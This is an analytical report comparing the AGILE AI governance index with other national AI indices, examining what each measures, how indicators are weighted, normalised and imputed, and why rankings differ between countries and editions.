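# The AGILE Index compared with other national AI indices

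## The indices and what each sets out to measure

The AGILE Index (AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index) scores and compares how countries govern artificial intelligence. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation in Beijing, leads the group that makes it. The group published a first edition in February 2024 and a much larger one in July 2025, which scores 40 countries on 43 indicators.

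Many indices now compare countries on AI. *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes* (Puerta Pereira, 2025) has separate entries for nine of them. The indices most similar to AGILE come from five publishers: Stanford University, the British news company Tortoise Media, the consultancy Oxford Insights, the Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). These indices set out to measure different things, which matters more than any difference in how they calculate scores. An index of how much AI countries have and an index of how well they protect people from it can place the same country at opposite ends of their rankings, and both can be right.

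### The parts of a composite index

Most of these publications are composite indices, which combine many separate measurements into a single score. Each measured item, such as whether a country has a national AI law, is called an indicator. AGILE groups its indicators into dimensions and its dimensions into pillars. The weight of an indicator, dimension or pillar is the share of the total score that it determines.

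*AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) scores a country's AI strategy on four yes-or-no indicators: whether the country has released a national strategy, and whether that strategy has an implementation plan, mentions training, and has an ethical component. Each yes earns 100 points and each no earns 0, and the dimension score is the average of the four. A country whose strategy has a plan and an ethical component but doesn't mention training would score 100, 100, 0 and 100 on the indicators, for a dimension score of 75.

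The strategy dimension is one of seven in its pillar, and the pillar is one of four. AGILE takes plain averages here at both levels, so the dimension has a weight of 1/7 × 1/4, or about 3.6% of the total, and each of its four indicators about 0.9%. The country therefore loses a little under one point out of 100 for the missing passage on training.

Plain averaging still involves choosing weights, because how the indicators are grouped determines how much each one counts. The dimension for exposure to AI risk, for example, shares its pillar with only one other dimension, so its weight is 12.5%, three and a half times that of strategy.

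### AGILE

The 2025 edition lists four institutions: the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, the Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment, and the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, part of the Institute of Automation. Zeng is the director or founding head of all four. A Chinese government science and technology programme and Beijing's municipal science commission funded the work. Zeng also sits on a national committee for AI governance in China and has served on the United Nations' advisory body on AI.

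The AGILE Index is state-funded, its chief scientist has an official role in the field it scores, and its 2025 edition puts China first. These facts are a good reason to examine the scoring rules, many of which the team prints in an appendix, but they don't show that the scores are biased.

The AGILE Index and its four pillars are based on the idea that "the level of governance should match the level of development." Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2024) explained in *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2024* that too little governance lets AI harm society, while too much stifles invention.

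The AI Development Level pillar covers research, infrastructure and industry. These are capacity measures, which indicate how much AI a country develops or could use. AI Governance Environment combines a country's exposure to AI incidents with its general readiness to govern, so a high score means fewer incidents and greater readiness. AI Governance Instruments covers the tools a state uses to steer AI: strategies, public bodies, principles, impact assessments, standards, laws and participation in international agreements. The last pillar, AI Governance Effectiveness, covers public understanding and acceptance of AI, inclusion of women and disadvantaged groups, openness of data and models, and research on governance. Its name overstates what it measures, because a country with optimistic survey responses and an active open-source community can score well whether or not it enforces its AI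 rules.

The total score does not measure how well a country satisfies the matching principle. A poor country with a small AI industry and a modest set of rules to suit it can satisfy the principle and still rank near the bottom, because the score averages the four pillars and so rises with more AI as well as with more rules. To see the match, one has to compare the pillars, as Zeng and colleagues do when they sort countries into four types. One type, the "Governance Shortfallers", consists of countries such as Ireland and Israel, where AI has developed faster than the rules. This sorting is probably more informative about the principle than the ranking is.

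The first edition of the AGILE Index, dated 4 February 2024, covered 14 countries: the Group of Seven, the five original BRICS members (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa), Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. It used 39 indicators in 18 dimensions. The 2025 edition covers 40 countries, uses 43 indicators in 17 dimensions and draws on more than 20 additional data sources. Work on AI for the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, previously a separate dimension, is now part of the governance research dimension.

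The AGILE Index does not appear to have a 2026 edition. The similarly named *Global AI Governance Index (2026)* (2026), which the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance published that summer, is a separate index by a different team, at Fudan University in Shanghai.

### The other five publishers

People who cite "the Stanford AI Index" may mean one of two things. The first is an annual report from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). The ninth edition, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), has nine chapters, covering topics from research and technical performance to the economy, medicine, education, policy and public opinion. It sets out to describe what is happening in AI through several hundred pages of charts, many of which compare countries on one measure at a time. For example, it reports that the United States has 5,427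 data centres, more than ten times the number in any other country, but ranks 24th for the share of people who use generative AI. The report does not combine these measures into an overall ranking.

Stanford HAI describes the report as independent, and says that much of the data in the field comes from organisations with a stake in the technology. Some of the report's own contributors could also be said to have such a stake. Outside partners support the work, and companies such as LinkedIn and McKinsey supply data. Most members of the steering committee are academics, but it also includes people with posts at Anthropic, Google, Salesforce and JPMorgan Chase.

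Stanford's other product, the Global AI Vibrancy Tool, does rank countries. It is meant to show how active a country's AI ecosystem is, in areas that include publications, investment, infrastructure and policy. Stanford HAI launched it in 2017 and rebuilt it in 2024. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024) describes the rebuilt version, which covers 36 countries and has 42 indicators in eight pillars. A panel of experts sets the default weights, but the choice of weights is partly a matter of opinion, and visitors to the website can change them and see how the ranking changes. Stanford HAI's *Global AI Power Rankings* describes this feature as unique among national AI indices.

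The current release dates from November 2025. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) mentions data through 2024 and a "streamlined indicator set" but does not give the number of indicators on its release page, and press accounts disagree. AI Spectrum India's *India ranks third in Global AI Vibrancy Index* gives 23 indicators in seven pillars, with education, workforce and diversity merged into one talent pillar. Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub* gives 42 indicators in eight areas. Those figures match the 2024 release, which suggests that Outlook Business copied an old description. A count of 23 also fits much better with a set that Stanford had just trimmed. The institute plans another update by the end of 2026.

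Tortoise Media's Global AI Index is the most openly competitive of the group. It aims to show which countries lead the global AI race and why, according to the trade site SecurityInformed. The fifth edition, published in 2024, covers 83 countries, up from 62. It measures both scale, a country's total AI capacity, and intensity, its capacity relative to population and the size of the economy. Including intensity lets a small state such as Singapore appear alongside much larger countries. According to the data site Voronoi, the 2024 edition used 122 indicators under three pillars, Implementation, Innovation and Investment, which divide into seven sub-pillars: talent, infrastructure, operating environment, research, development, commercial ecosystem and government strategy. Government action is thus a small part of the index, and it is included largely as support for a country's competitiveness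 in AI.

Tortoise bought *The Observer*, the British Sunday newspaper, in 2025, and a sixth edition of the index came out that year. *Global AI Index 2025*, a summary by the technology company Comland, credits the index to both Tortoise and *The Observer* and lists the same three pillars.

Oxford Insights' Government AI Readiness Index focuses on governments and covers 195 countries, the most of any ranking here. Oxford Insights advises governments on public services, and its chief executive writes that it has supported many of them in their work on AI, so it has worked with some of the states it scores. The acknowledgements list authors, researchers and an advisory council but no outside funder.

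Until the 2025 edition, the index's question was how ready a government was to use AI in delivering public services. The 2024 edition covered 188 countries, as the Tashkent Times reported, and UCLA's *Data Critique* describes its framework as 40 indicators in three pillars: Government, Technology Sector, and Data & Infrastructure. For 2025, Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) replaced the old question with a broader one: "To what extent can a government harness AI to benefit the public?" They give three reasons. The public can gain from AI in schools and hospitals as well as in government offices. A government also has to deal with the harm that AI does, which the old question left out. And officials who consult the index want advice on their whole response to AI.

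The new framework has 69 indicators in 14 dimensions and six pillars: Policy Capacity, Governance, AI Infrastructure, Public Sector Adoption, Development and Diffusion, and Resilience. The important change for a comparison with AGILE is that governance now has its own pillar, which covers the principles a government promotes for AI, how far its own public sector follows them, and the environment for regulatory compliance. The framework is intended to avoid prescribing a method, on the view that a country that relies on guidelines and voluntary codes may reach the same goals as one that legislates. Resilience adds the management of social, economic and environmental disruption and of risks to national security. These changes bring the index somewhat closer to what AGILE measures. They also mean that a country's rise or fall between 2024 and 2025 can't be read simply as a change in performance.

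Oxford Insights published its 2025 report in December 2025 and replaced it in January 2026, so the January version is the one to use. Cruz (2025), in *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index*, used the December release and reported China in sixth place, but the January version ranks it eighth. In late October 2026, the menu on the Oxford Insights website still featured the 2025 edition and listed no successor.

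The Global Index on Responsible AI is the closest to AGILE in subject but differs from it most in outlook. The Global Center on AI Governance publishes it. Canada's International Development Research Centre and the British foreign ministry paid for most of the work, with further funds from the Canadian government and the Inter-American Development Bank. The second edition, *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026), assesses whether governments govern AI in ways that protect rights, serve the public interest and help the people most exposed to harm. AGILE's standard is governance in proportion to development, whereas this index starts from human rights, so by its standard a country owes its people protection however little AI it produces.

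The 2026 edition covers 135 countries and jurisdictions and uses 38 indicators. Of these, 37 are grouped into three pillars: AI Policy has 17, CSO Engagement has five on the role of civil society organisations, and Enabling Conditions has 15 on background matters such as the rule of law. The remaining indicator lowers a country's final score if there is credible evidence that its government has used AI in unacceptable ways.

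The index also has five dimensions, which deal with the use of AI in public services, safety and trust, jobs and skills, ethics and sustainability, and the inclusion of diverse groups. These cut across the pillars, so each dimension has its own indicators on policy and on civil society, whereas in AGILE each dimension sits inside a pillar.

Much of the evidence comes first-hand from researchers in each country, who answered questionnaires with up to 382 questions in total. Together they assessed 376 government frameworks, 828 government initiatives and 615 projects by civil society groups. The data covers November 2023 to September 2025, so more recent laws are missing. The index leaves out the conduct of AI companies and the quality of individual AI systems. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that, under their design, a government that commits serious abuses with AI may still score fairly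 well on everything else.

The OECD, an intergovernmental body funded by its member states, launched its AI Policy Observatory in February 2020, the year after its members adopted a set of AI principles. The Observatory publishes information about AI in different countries without scoring or ranking them, so readers have to compare countries themselves. Its policy database, run with the European Commission, holds more than 1,000 strategies, laws and programmes from about 70 countries and the European Union. It also publishes live data on research, investment, skills and jobs, and its incident monitor scans news reports for cases in which AI systems caused harm or came close to it.

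| Index | Question asked | Countries | Indicators | Latest edition | Overall ranking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGILE Index | Does the level of AI governance match the level of AI development? | 40 | 43 | July 2025 | Yes |
| Stanford AI Index report | What is happening in AI? | Varies by chart | No fixed set | April 2026 | No |
| Stanford Global AI Vibrancy Tool | How active is a country's AI ecosystem? | 36 | 23, by press account (42 in 2024) | November 2025 | Yes, with adjustable weights |
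| Tortoise Global AI Index | Which countries lead the AI race, and why? | 83 (2024 edition) | 122 (2024 edition) | 2025 | Yes |
| Oxford Insights Government AI Readiness Index | How far can a government harness AI to benefit the public? | 195 | 69 | 2025 edition, in its January 2026 version | Yes |
| Global Index on Responsible AI | Do governments govern AI in ways that protect rights and the people most exposed to harm? | 135 | 38, including one penalty | 2026 | Yes |
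| OECD AI Policy Observatory | What are governments doing about AI? | About 70, plus the EU | No fixed set | Continuous updates | None in the three resources described |

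## How the indices measure governance and where they share data

Of the AGILE Index's 43 indicators, nine measure AI development, four the governance environment, 13 governance instruments and 17 effectiveness. Only the 13 instrument indicators, fewer than a third of the total, record what governments have done about AI. They are the natural place to start a comparison because the other indices also record strategies, laws and public bodies.

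### The seven kinds of instrument

Zeng and colleagues group the 13 indicators into seven dimensions. They fill in nearly all the indicators through desk research, looking for public documents as of March 2025 and usually answering yes or no. The closest counterpart is the AI Policy pillar of the Global Index on Responsible AI, which covers 17 topics, from children's rights to public procurement. *Global Index on Responsible AI Conceptual Framework and Methodology* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) describes a more detailed search. Researchers in each country look for up to two government documents, called frameworks, on each topic and record each one's type and contents.

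| Instrument | What AGILE records | Nearest record in the Global Index on Responsible AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Whether a national AI strategy exists and whether it includes a plan, training and ethics | Whether civil society helped to draft the national AI policy and has a continuing role in it |
| Governance bodies | Whether the country has set up or designated one | Independent oversight bodies, as evidence that a government is carrying out a framework |
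| Principles | Whether the government has issued national principles or norms | Frameworks on particular principles, such as fairness, transparency and human oversight |
| Impact assessment | Whether the government has introduced a mechanism for it | Frameworks on impact assessment, and government action on them |
| Standards and certification | Whether the government has developed national mechanisms | Standards and certification schemes, as evidence that a government is carrying out a framework |
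| Legislation | Whether the country has a general AI law, a law on one field such as self-driving cars, and a data protection law that covers AI | For each topic, whether the framework is binding, whom it covers and whether it exempts defence |
| International engagement | Participation in nine agreements and meetings, and in the international committee on AI standards | None |

According to Zeng and colleagues, all 40 countries in the AGILE Index now have a national AI strategy, so the yes-or-no indicator for having one no longer affects their ranking. Adams and colleagues found that only 73 of 135 countries had adopted a national AI policy or an equivalent, so the indicator would matter again if the index covered more of the world. AGILE's indicator for implementation plans is stricter, since a strategy passes only if it sets measurable targets or proposes specific actions.

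Researchers can also disagree about whether a country has an AI strategy. Zeng and colleagues credit South Africa with one in 2025, while Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists the country's strategy as still under development. The two teams probably differ on whether a preliminary document counts.

The indices differ most in how they measure international engagement. AGILE gives credit for signing declarations and attending meetings, and France, Japan and South Korea took part in everything on its list. Some of these commitments are easy to make. Of the 40 countries, only Russia did not join the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement. Adams and colleagues count an international agreement as evidence only if it is binding within the country, because they don't want to count promises that give people no rights at home.

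The remaining publishers record less about these instruments, or record it for other purposes. Unlike AGILE, Oxford Insights checks whether the public sector follows the government's AI principles. The Vibrancy Tool and Tortoise count policy as only one part of a country's strength in AI, though Zeng and colleagues note that Tortoise has recently added an indicator on AI ethics. Besides its unscored policy database, the OECD has the OECD.AI Index, published in 2026. Adeleke and colleagues describe it as tracking how far countries have put the OECD's AI principles into effect. Its indicators cover policy, infrastructure, research, skills and international cooperation.

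### What each index would make of one law

South Korea's parliament passed a Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence on 26 December 2024, to take effect in January 2026. The 2025 AGILE Index gives the Act half credit because it was approved but not yet in force.

Researchers for the Global Index on Responsible AI would consider the Act separately under each of the 17 topics it addresses. They would note that it is binding and record whether it applies to the state as well as to companies, exempts defence, names a body to implement it and provides for monitoring. They would also record whether the government consulted outsiders. Then they would look for actions the government had taken to carry out the Act.

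Stanford HAI counts the AI-related laws that countries pass. South Korea passed 17 between 2016 and 2025, the second most in the G20 after the United States, which passed 25. South Korea's Basic Act adds one to the count, the same as a narrow law on a single use of AI, and Stanford HAI warns that the number of laws does not measure their significance.

Under Oxford Insights' framework, the Act would help to show that companies have rules to comply with, but a country with voluntary codes that served the same purpose could score equally well. In Tortoise's index, the Act could affect only the small part that covers government action. The OECD's database would contain a description of the Act but no assessment of its merit.

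How an index defines a law can matter even more. Zeng and colleagues cite the United States as an example of a country with a comprehensive AI law in force and give it full marks, while Stanford HAI says the country lacks comprehensive federal AI legislation. Part of the explanation is that AGILE accepts any legally binding document, including executive orders and court precedents. The score is still hard to understand, because the US government repealed its main executive order on AI safety in January 2025, two months before AGILE's data collection closed, and another part of the AGILE report cites that repeal as a reason for a lower American score.

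Stanford's narrower definition has the opposite effect on China, which has a single law in its count. Chinese regulators, not the legislature, issued the country's rules on labelling AI-generated content. AGILE includes rules of that kind, but a count of bills passed is likely to miss them.

AGILE gives every EU member state full marks for the EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. When AGILE's data collection closed, only the first phase of the Act applied, mainly bans on certain uses, and the duties for general-purpose models were still five months away. Full marks seem inconsistent with the half credit AGILE gives South Korea for a law that had not yet taken effect.

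Adams and colleagues also count the AI Act for each member state. They accept it, together with two other EU laws, as a binding framework on 10 of their 17 topics, but look for evidence of implementation in each country separately. The AI Act accounts for 51 of the 76 gains in enforceability they record across all countries and topics since the first edition of their index.

### The sources they have in common

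If two teams independently reach the same result, that is some reason to trust it. That reason is much weaker if both used the same data, because any error in the data will appear in both results.

AGILE's industry dimension has only two indicators, private investment in AI and newly funded AI companies, and AGILE takes the figures for both from the 2025 edition of the Stanford AI Index. A country's AGILE score for industry can't confirm Stanford's investment figures for that country because it rescales the same data. For large AI systems, AGILE relies on the research group Epoch AI, whose data Stanford HAI also uses to count models and supercomputers.

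AGILE counts AI incidents using four sources, including the OECD's incident monitor, and takes figures on internet use among women, older people and the poor from an OECD toolkit. It measures a country's general readiness to govern using the World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators, the UN's indices of human development and e-government, and the International Telecommunication Union's cybersecurity index. The Global Index on Responsible AI uses the same cybersecurity index, along with the World Bank's rule-of-law measure and government technology data. Stanford HAI's map of national AI strategies builds on data from Oxford Insights.

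Two indices that share data can agree moderately well even when the rest of their evidence is unrelated. Suppose each takes half its score from the same dataset, X, and half from its own evidence, U for one and V for the other. The two scores are then (X + U)/2 and (X + V)/2. If X, U and V are uncorrelated and each has variance σ² across countries, the covariance of the two scores is σ²/4, all of it from X, and the variance of each score is σ²/2. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives a correlation of 0.5, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

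The effect shrinks quickly as the shared part gets smaller. If the two indices shared only a fifth of their scores, the correlation in this example would be about 0.06. AGILE's direct overlap with any other index is probably closer to this second case, so shared data is a more serious problem for comparing single dimensions, such as industry, than total scores. National wealth may be a bigger common influence, because richer countries tend to score higher both on AGILE as a whole and on the general measures of government that several of these indices use.

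The evidence on governance instruments is more independent than the evidence on investment. Zeng and colleagues did their own desk research for the AGILE Index, and 23 of the 38 indicators in the Global Index on Responsible AI come from its own survey. If both teams find that a country has binding rules on AI, their agreement is stronger evidence than a match on investment would be. However, both teams tied their indicators to UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, so they started from similar ideas of what to look for.

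### Rules on paper and rules in practice

Despite its name, AGILE's effectiveness pillar does not show whether a country enforces the instruments on the index's list. Its data on public understanding of AI include school mathematics results, the number of people taking courses on the website Coursera, and Google searches. Most of its data on attitudes come from surveys by the polling company Ipsos. The inclusion indicators cover the share of women among AI researchers and internet use among disadvantaged groups, and the openness indicators count contributions to popular open models, datasets and software.

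The last group counts AI papers as governance research if their titles contain a keyword such as "privacy" or "transparency", so a technical paper on encrypting training data could qualify. The pillar includes no data on fines, inspections, audits, complaints or court cases.

AGILE's effectiveness pillar seems to have little to do with how well rules work. High-income countries average 58 points for governance instruments and 43 for effectiveness, while middle-income countries average 38 and 46. Rules are unlikely to work better in the countries that have fewer of them. A more likely explanation is that people in countries such as Indonesia and Mexico are more optimistic about AI, as the surveys show, and that this optimism raises their effectiveness scores.

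The incident count comes closer to measuring harm, but a database can include only the incidents that someone reports. The OECD monitor works from news reports. The AGILE team's separate *Global Index for AI Safety* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the monitor's yearly totals as 366 incidents in 2022, 3,902 in 2023 and 7,979 in 2024 up to October. AI did spread quickly after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, but the harm it caused is unlikely to have risen more than tenfold in a single year. Journalists' growing interest in AI probably explains a good part of the increase.

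This affects the country scores because AGILE treats more incidents as a worse result. AGILE partly adjusts for a country's size by also comparing incidents with GDP, and it uses four databases, which helps fill gaps in any one of them. Neither step corrects for the difference between a country with a free press that investigates and one where newspapers don't look into police use of facial recognition.

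The Global Index on Responsible AI has the same difficulty with its penalty for governments that use AI in unacceptable ways. Its researchers found credible evidence of such use by 35 governments, including those of Canada, Germany and the Netherlands as well as China and Belarus. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence may be easier to find in more transparent countries.

Their index goes further than AGILE on implementation, though, because it includes implementation evidence, meaning proof that a government is carrying out a written rule or policy. When researchers find a framework on a topic, they search for up to three government actions that put it into effect, such as an oversight body, an audit, a public register or a training programme. They must support each answer with a public source. Country or regional reviewers check the answers first, then a global reviewer checks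 them, and a central team looks for inconsistencies between countries. A framework with no such action counts as an implementation gap.

Only 15 of the 135 countries have both a policy and a government initiative on public procurement of AI. Brazil is one of them. Its national AI strategy sets out how public bodies should buy AI systems, and five government agencies built an online platform to support such purchases.

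Adams and colleagues covered 135 countries and 17 topics, which gives 2,295 cases of one country and one topic each. Governments had an active framework in about 42% of cases, and the researchers found evidence of implementation in 55% of those. They therefore found both a written commitment and some sign of action on it in roughly 23% of all cases. In Global South countries, by which they mean developing economies in the UN's classification, 45% of cases with an active framework had implementation evidence. The share was also below average for some topics, such as gender equality and AI, where 24 of the 55 countries with a framework had implementation evidence.

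The 55% is generous in that even a modest action counts. The most common action was a training course or workshop, which researchers found in 70 countries. Only 28 or 29 countries had independent oversight bodies (the report gives both numbers), and 16 had advisory processes involving several groups of stakeholders. A government that trains some officials in AI ethics has acted on its policy, but the training doesn't give people outside the government a way to challenge a decision.

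In another respect, the figure may be too low, because the researchers could count only what they could find publicly, and governments differ in how much they publish. Some of the gap between the Global South and the rest may therefore be due to differences in documentation. In a foreword to the report, Robert Opp of the UN Development Programme also cautions against reading low implementation scores as a lack of ambition, since many of these countries lack money, infrastructure and technical staff.

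Even good evidence that a rule has been implemented doesn't show that it works. A regulator may exist, have a budget and publish reports without preventing any harm. Adeleke and colleagues state that their index "does not directly assess the effectiveness of these measures" and does not measure what AI systems do to people's rights. Stanford HAI similarly describes its map of national strategies as showing policy intent and not progress.

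### The AGILE team's index of AI safety

The Global Index for AI Safety, which Zeng's group released in February 2025, applies the AGILE approach to the narrower subject of safety. It covers 40 countries and has six pillars. Two of them deal with national AI safety institutes and preparation for existential risk, which the main index largely omits. Existential risk is the danger that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

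Nine of the 40 countries had set up or designated a national AI safety institution, as had the EU. Counting institutions by name has limits, however. The list includes Argentina's "Artificial Intelligence Unit for Security", but the government notice it cites is about new tools against cybercrime, which suggests that the unit uses AI for policing and does not test whether AI is safe.

The list also went out of date quickly. The British institute changed its name from AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, one week after the index came out, according to a note on the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). The US government renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports. An indicator that records only whether an institution exists would have the same value before and after such changes,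 even if the institution's priorities had shifted.

The index also found safety-related laws or technical frameworks in 17 countries, but most of the laws covered cybersecurity and information security, and few were written specifically for AI.

Zeng and colleagues found no government strategy on existential risk in any of the 40 countries. For companies, they used grades from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. Anthropic received the highest grade, a D+. The graded companies came from only three countries: the United States, the United Kingdom and China.

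## How evidence becomes a score

The AGILE team uses fixed rules to score answers to questions such as whether a country has an AI law. It scores quantities, such as the number of AI companies, by comparing the country with the other 39.

### Scoring the law

On the indicator for comprehensive AI law, a country scores 100 if it has a law in force, 50 if it has only a draft, and 0 if it has neither. Zeng and colleagues count a law only if it is national, deals specifically with AI and covers AI in general. A draft counts only if outsiders can read it, so Indonesia, which had plans for a law but no published text, scores 0. A regional law such as the EU's counts as national law once it applies, but a regional draft earns no points.

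The other two legal indicators are each scored 0 or 100. A country gets 100 on the first if it has published a law on one field of AI, and 100 on the second if it has a data protection law that covers AI.

Readers can check scores like these against the documents, but the steps between scores are large. South Korea's Act received the same 50 points as any readable draft, even though parliament had already passed it.

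### From counts to a common scale

Quantities need normalisation, which converts measurements in different units to one common scale, here 0 to 100. The basic formula is:

score = 25 × (country's figure − mean) / σ + 50

A country at the average scores 50. The team raises scores below 0 to 0 and lowers scores above 100 to 100.

Both editions call σ the variance, but the team evidently uses the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. In the 2024 edition, Zeng and colleagues work through an example using the number of important machine-learning systems from each of 14 countries. The mean is 32.1 and σ is 67.0. China has 44 systems, so the formula gives 25 × (44 − 32.1) / 67.0 + 50, or about 54, which matches the printed score. Dividing by the variance, about 4,489, would give China 50.1 and even the United States, with 255 systems, only 51.

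With the standard deviation, the United States would score 133, which the team cuts to 100. The US figure is so large that most other countries' scores end up close together. Japan, with two systems, gets 39, not far below China. To separate them, the team uses what it calls percentile-fit normalisation. Each round fixes the scores of the highest group of countries, removes those countries and rescales the rest on a lower range. In the example, the first round fixes only the United States, and the second fixes the United Kingdom, Canada and China. The printed figures fit a midpoint that falls from 50 to 37.5, 25 and finally 12.5.

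China's final score is 65 and Japan's is 15. The gap between them grows from 15 points to 50, while the gap between the United States and China shrinks from 46 to 35. The method therefore favours countries that have a substantial amount of AI but far less than the leader, at the expense of countries that have very little.

For many quantities, the team scores both the total and its ratio to population or GDP, then averages the two. A large country with 90 for its total and 20 for its ratio scores 55, the same as a small country with 20 and 90. Size still helps, but less than it would in an index of totals. For AI incidents, the team subtracts the result from 100, so a score of 80 counts as 20 in the country's pillar.

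The methodology describes a further adjustment that brings the average of each dimension back to 50, except for dimensions based on surveys and governance instruments, but the team does not seem to have applied it to all the others. High-income countries average 48 for AI development and middle-income countries 24, which puts the overall average well below 50. For governance environment, the two groups average 71 and 72. Outsiders would therefore struggle to reproduce the scores exactly.

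### Missing values

The AGILE team imputes missing values, which means it fills them in with estimates. If the previous year's figure is available, the team multiplies it by the indicator's average growth across all countries. Otherwise it uses the country's own scores, replacing a missing indicator with the average of the available indicators in its dimension and a missing dimension with its pillar's average.

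Filling in a missing indicator with the country's own average has the same effect as leaving it out. If a country scores 60, 70 and 80 on three of four indicators, the team enters 70 for the fourth and the dimension score stays at 70. Each of the three known indicators then counts for a third of the dimension score instead of a quarter. This must happen fairly often with public attitudes, because the Ipsos survey that AGILE uses covered 32 countries, at least eight fewer than the index needs.

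The Global Index on Responsible AI fills most gaps in its data with the average for the same indicator among countries of similar income in the same region. Adeleke and colleagues argue that this is probably better than estimating the missing value from a country's other indicators, since those cover different topics on different scales. Their argument also applies to AGILE's method. But averages from similar countries can be misleading too. Antigua and Barbuda and Palestine each moved at least ten places when the statisticians testing the index changed how they handled missing data.

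### The weights that follow from the grouping

Because AGILE takes plain averages at every level, each pillar has a weight of 25%, and the other weights follow from the grouping.

| Pillar | Dimension | Weight of dimension | Weight of each indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Research | 8.3% | 2.1% |
| Development | Infrastructure | 8.3% | 2.8% |
| Development | Industry | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| Environment | Exposure to AI risk | 12.5% | 12.5% |
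| Environment | General readiness to govern | 12.5% | 4.2% |
| Instruments | Strategy | 3.6% | 0.9% |
| Instruments | Bodies, principles, impact assessment, standards | 3.6% each | 3.6% |
| Instruments | Legislation | 3.6% | 1.2% |
| Instruments | International engagement | 3.6% | 1.8% |
| Effectiveness | Public understanding | 5% | 1.7% |
| Effectiveness | Social acceptance | 5% | 1.3% |
| Effectiveness | Inclusion | 5% | 1% |
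| Effectiveness | Openness | 5% | 2.5% |
| Effectiveness | Governance research | 5% | 1.7% |

Some of these weights are hard to defend. A government gains 3.6 points for publishing a set of AI principles, three times what it gains for having a comprehensive AI law in force. The only apparent reason is that principles are the only indicator in their dimension, while the law is one of three in its own.

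The incident indicator has more than ten times the weight of the comprehensive law. Half of the indicator depends on the total number of incidents, unadjusted for GDP, which puts large countries at a disadvantage. This total has a weight of about 6%, more than all three legal indicators combined.

A pillar's effect on the ranking also depends on how much countries differ on it. Scores range from 9.2 to 94.2 for development and from 10.7 to 99.9 for instruments, while the other two pillars vary less. Averaging the four pillars puts high-income countries about 10 points ahead of middle-income ones. Development adds 6 points to that lead and instruments add 5, while the other two pillars together reduce it by 1. High-income countries therefore tend to rank higher mainly because they have more AI and more written rules.

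### How China passed the United States

In the 2024 edition, the United States led with 72.3 points to China's 68.5. In 2025, China came first and the United States second. Zeng and colleagues attribute the American fall mainly to a more lenient approach to AI legislation. For example, they say the repeal of Executive Order 14110, President Biden's order on safe and trustworthy AI, lowered an indicator score because the country was now drafting new legislation. They credit China with more consistent and stable policies.

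According to the OECD's *Executive Order 14179* (2026), the order President Trump signed in January 2025 told federal agencies to take a pro-innovation, competition-oriented approach to AI. Under the scoring rules, that change in policy has little effect on the American total. A fall from 100 to 50 on the indicator for comprehensive law would lower the total by about 0.6 points (50 × 1.2%). Even a fall from 100 to 0 on all three legal indicators would lower it by only 3.6 points, less than the 3.8-point lead the United States had held.

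The repeal could have lowered the score more if the team had also counted the order under another dimension, such as impact assessment, where losing the single indicator would subtract a further 3.6 points. The team doesn't mention such a loss in its explanation. The indicator for comprehensive law doesn't seem to put China ahead either, because Zeng and colleagues list China among the countries still drafting such a law, which earns at most 50 points under their rules.

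The United States may not have lost those points at all, because the methodology gives it as an example of a country with full marks. The example remains in the revised version of the paper, which Zeng and colleagues posted on 30 July 2025, about three weeks after the first. Either the United States scored 50 and the example is out of date, or the example is right and the stated reason for the fall is wrong.

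Changes in method could account for much of the shift. The first edition had four legal indicators and the second has three, with different scoring rules. More importantly, the team compared quantities across 14 countries in the first edition and 40 in the second, which can change a country's score even if nothing in the country changes.

Adding countries to the index can change the scores of those already in it. If the index had included 26 more countries with no important machine-learning systems, the mean number of systems would have fallen from 32.1 to about 11, and the standard deviation from 67 to about 42. By the basic formula, China's score would have risen from 54 to about 70, while the United States would have stayed at 100 because scores are cut off there. The American lead would have narrowed from 46 points to about 30 with no change in either country's number of systems.

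The 0.6 points could have decided first place only if other changes had already brought the two countries almost level, in which case those changes would explain most of the shift. The index's Chinese origin isn't a sufficient explanation either, since the separate index from Fudan University put the United States first and China second in July 2026, according to China Daily's *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026).

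### What the other methods favour

Oxford Insights also calculates its score from averages. If its six pillars count equally, governance accounts for about a sixth of the total, whereas instruments account for a quarter of the AGILE score. As in AGILE, a country can make up for weak rules with good infrastructure.

The Vibrancy Tool's default weights openly reflect an expert panel's judgement of what is important, so its default ranking favours countries that are strong in those areas. AGILE also treats some things as more important than others, but only as an unintended effect of how it groups its indicators.

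Tortoise's intensity measures and AGILE's ratios both help small countries. But AGILE's yes-or-no indicators don't account for size, so a set of national principles earns 100 points whether the country is Singapore or India.

The Global Index on Responsible AI has the most detailed rules for scoring governance. On each of its 17 policy topics, a government can earn up to 22 points, 16 for written frameworks and 6 for action. Adeleke and colleagues give most of the 16 points according to the type of document. A binding law can earn 12, a guideline earns 7 and a draft earns 1. Up to four more points depend on whether the government consulted outsiders, whether the document applies across sectors, how it provides for implementation, and how fully it covers the topic.

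The score falls by 10% if the document exempts defence and security. On most topics, it falls by half if the country has only one framework and that framework covers only the state or only private actors. Each government action, up to three, adds 2 points.

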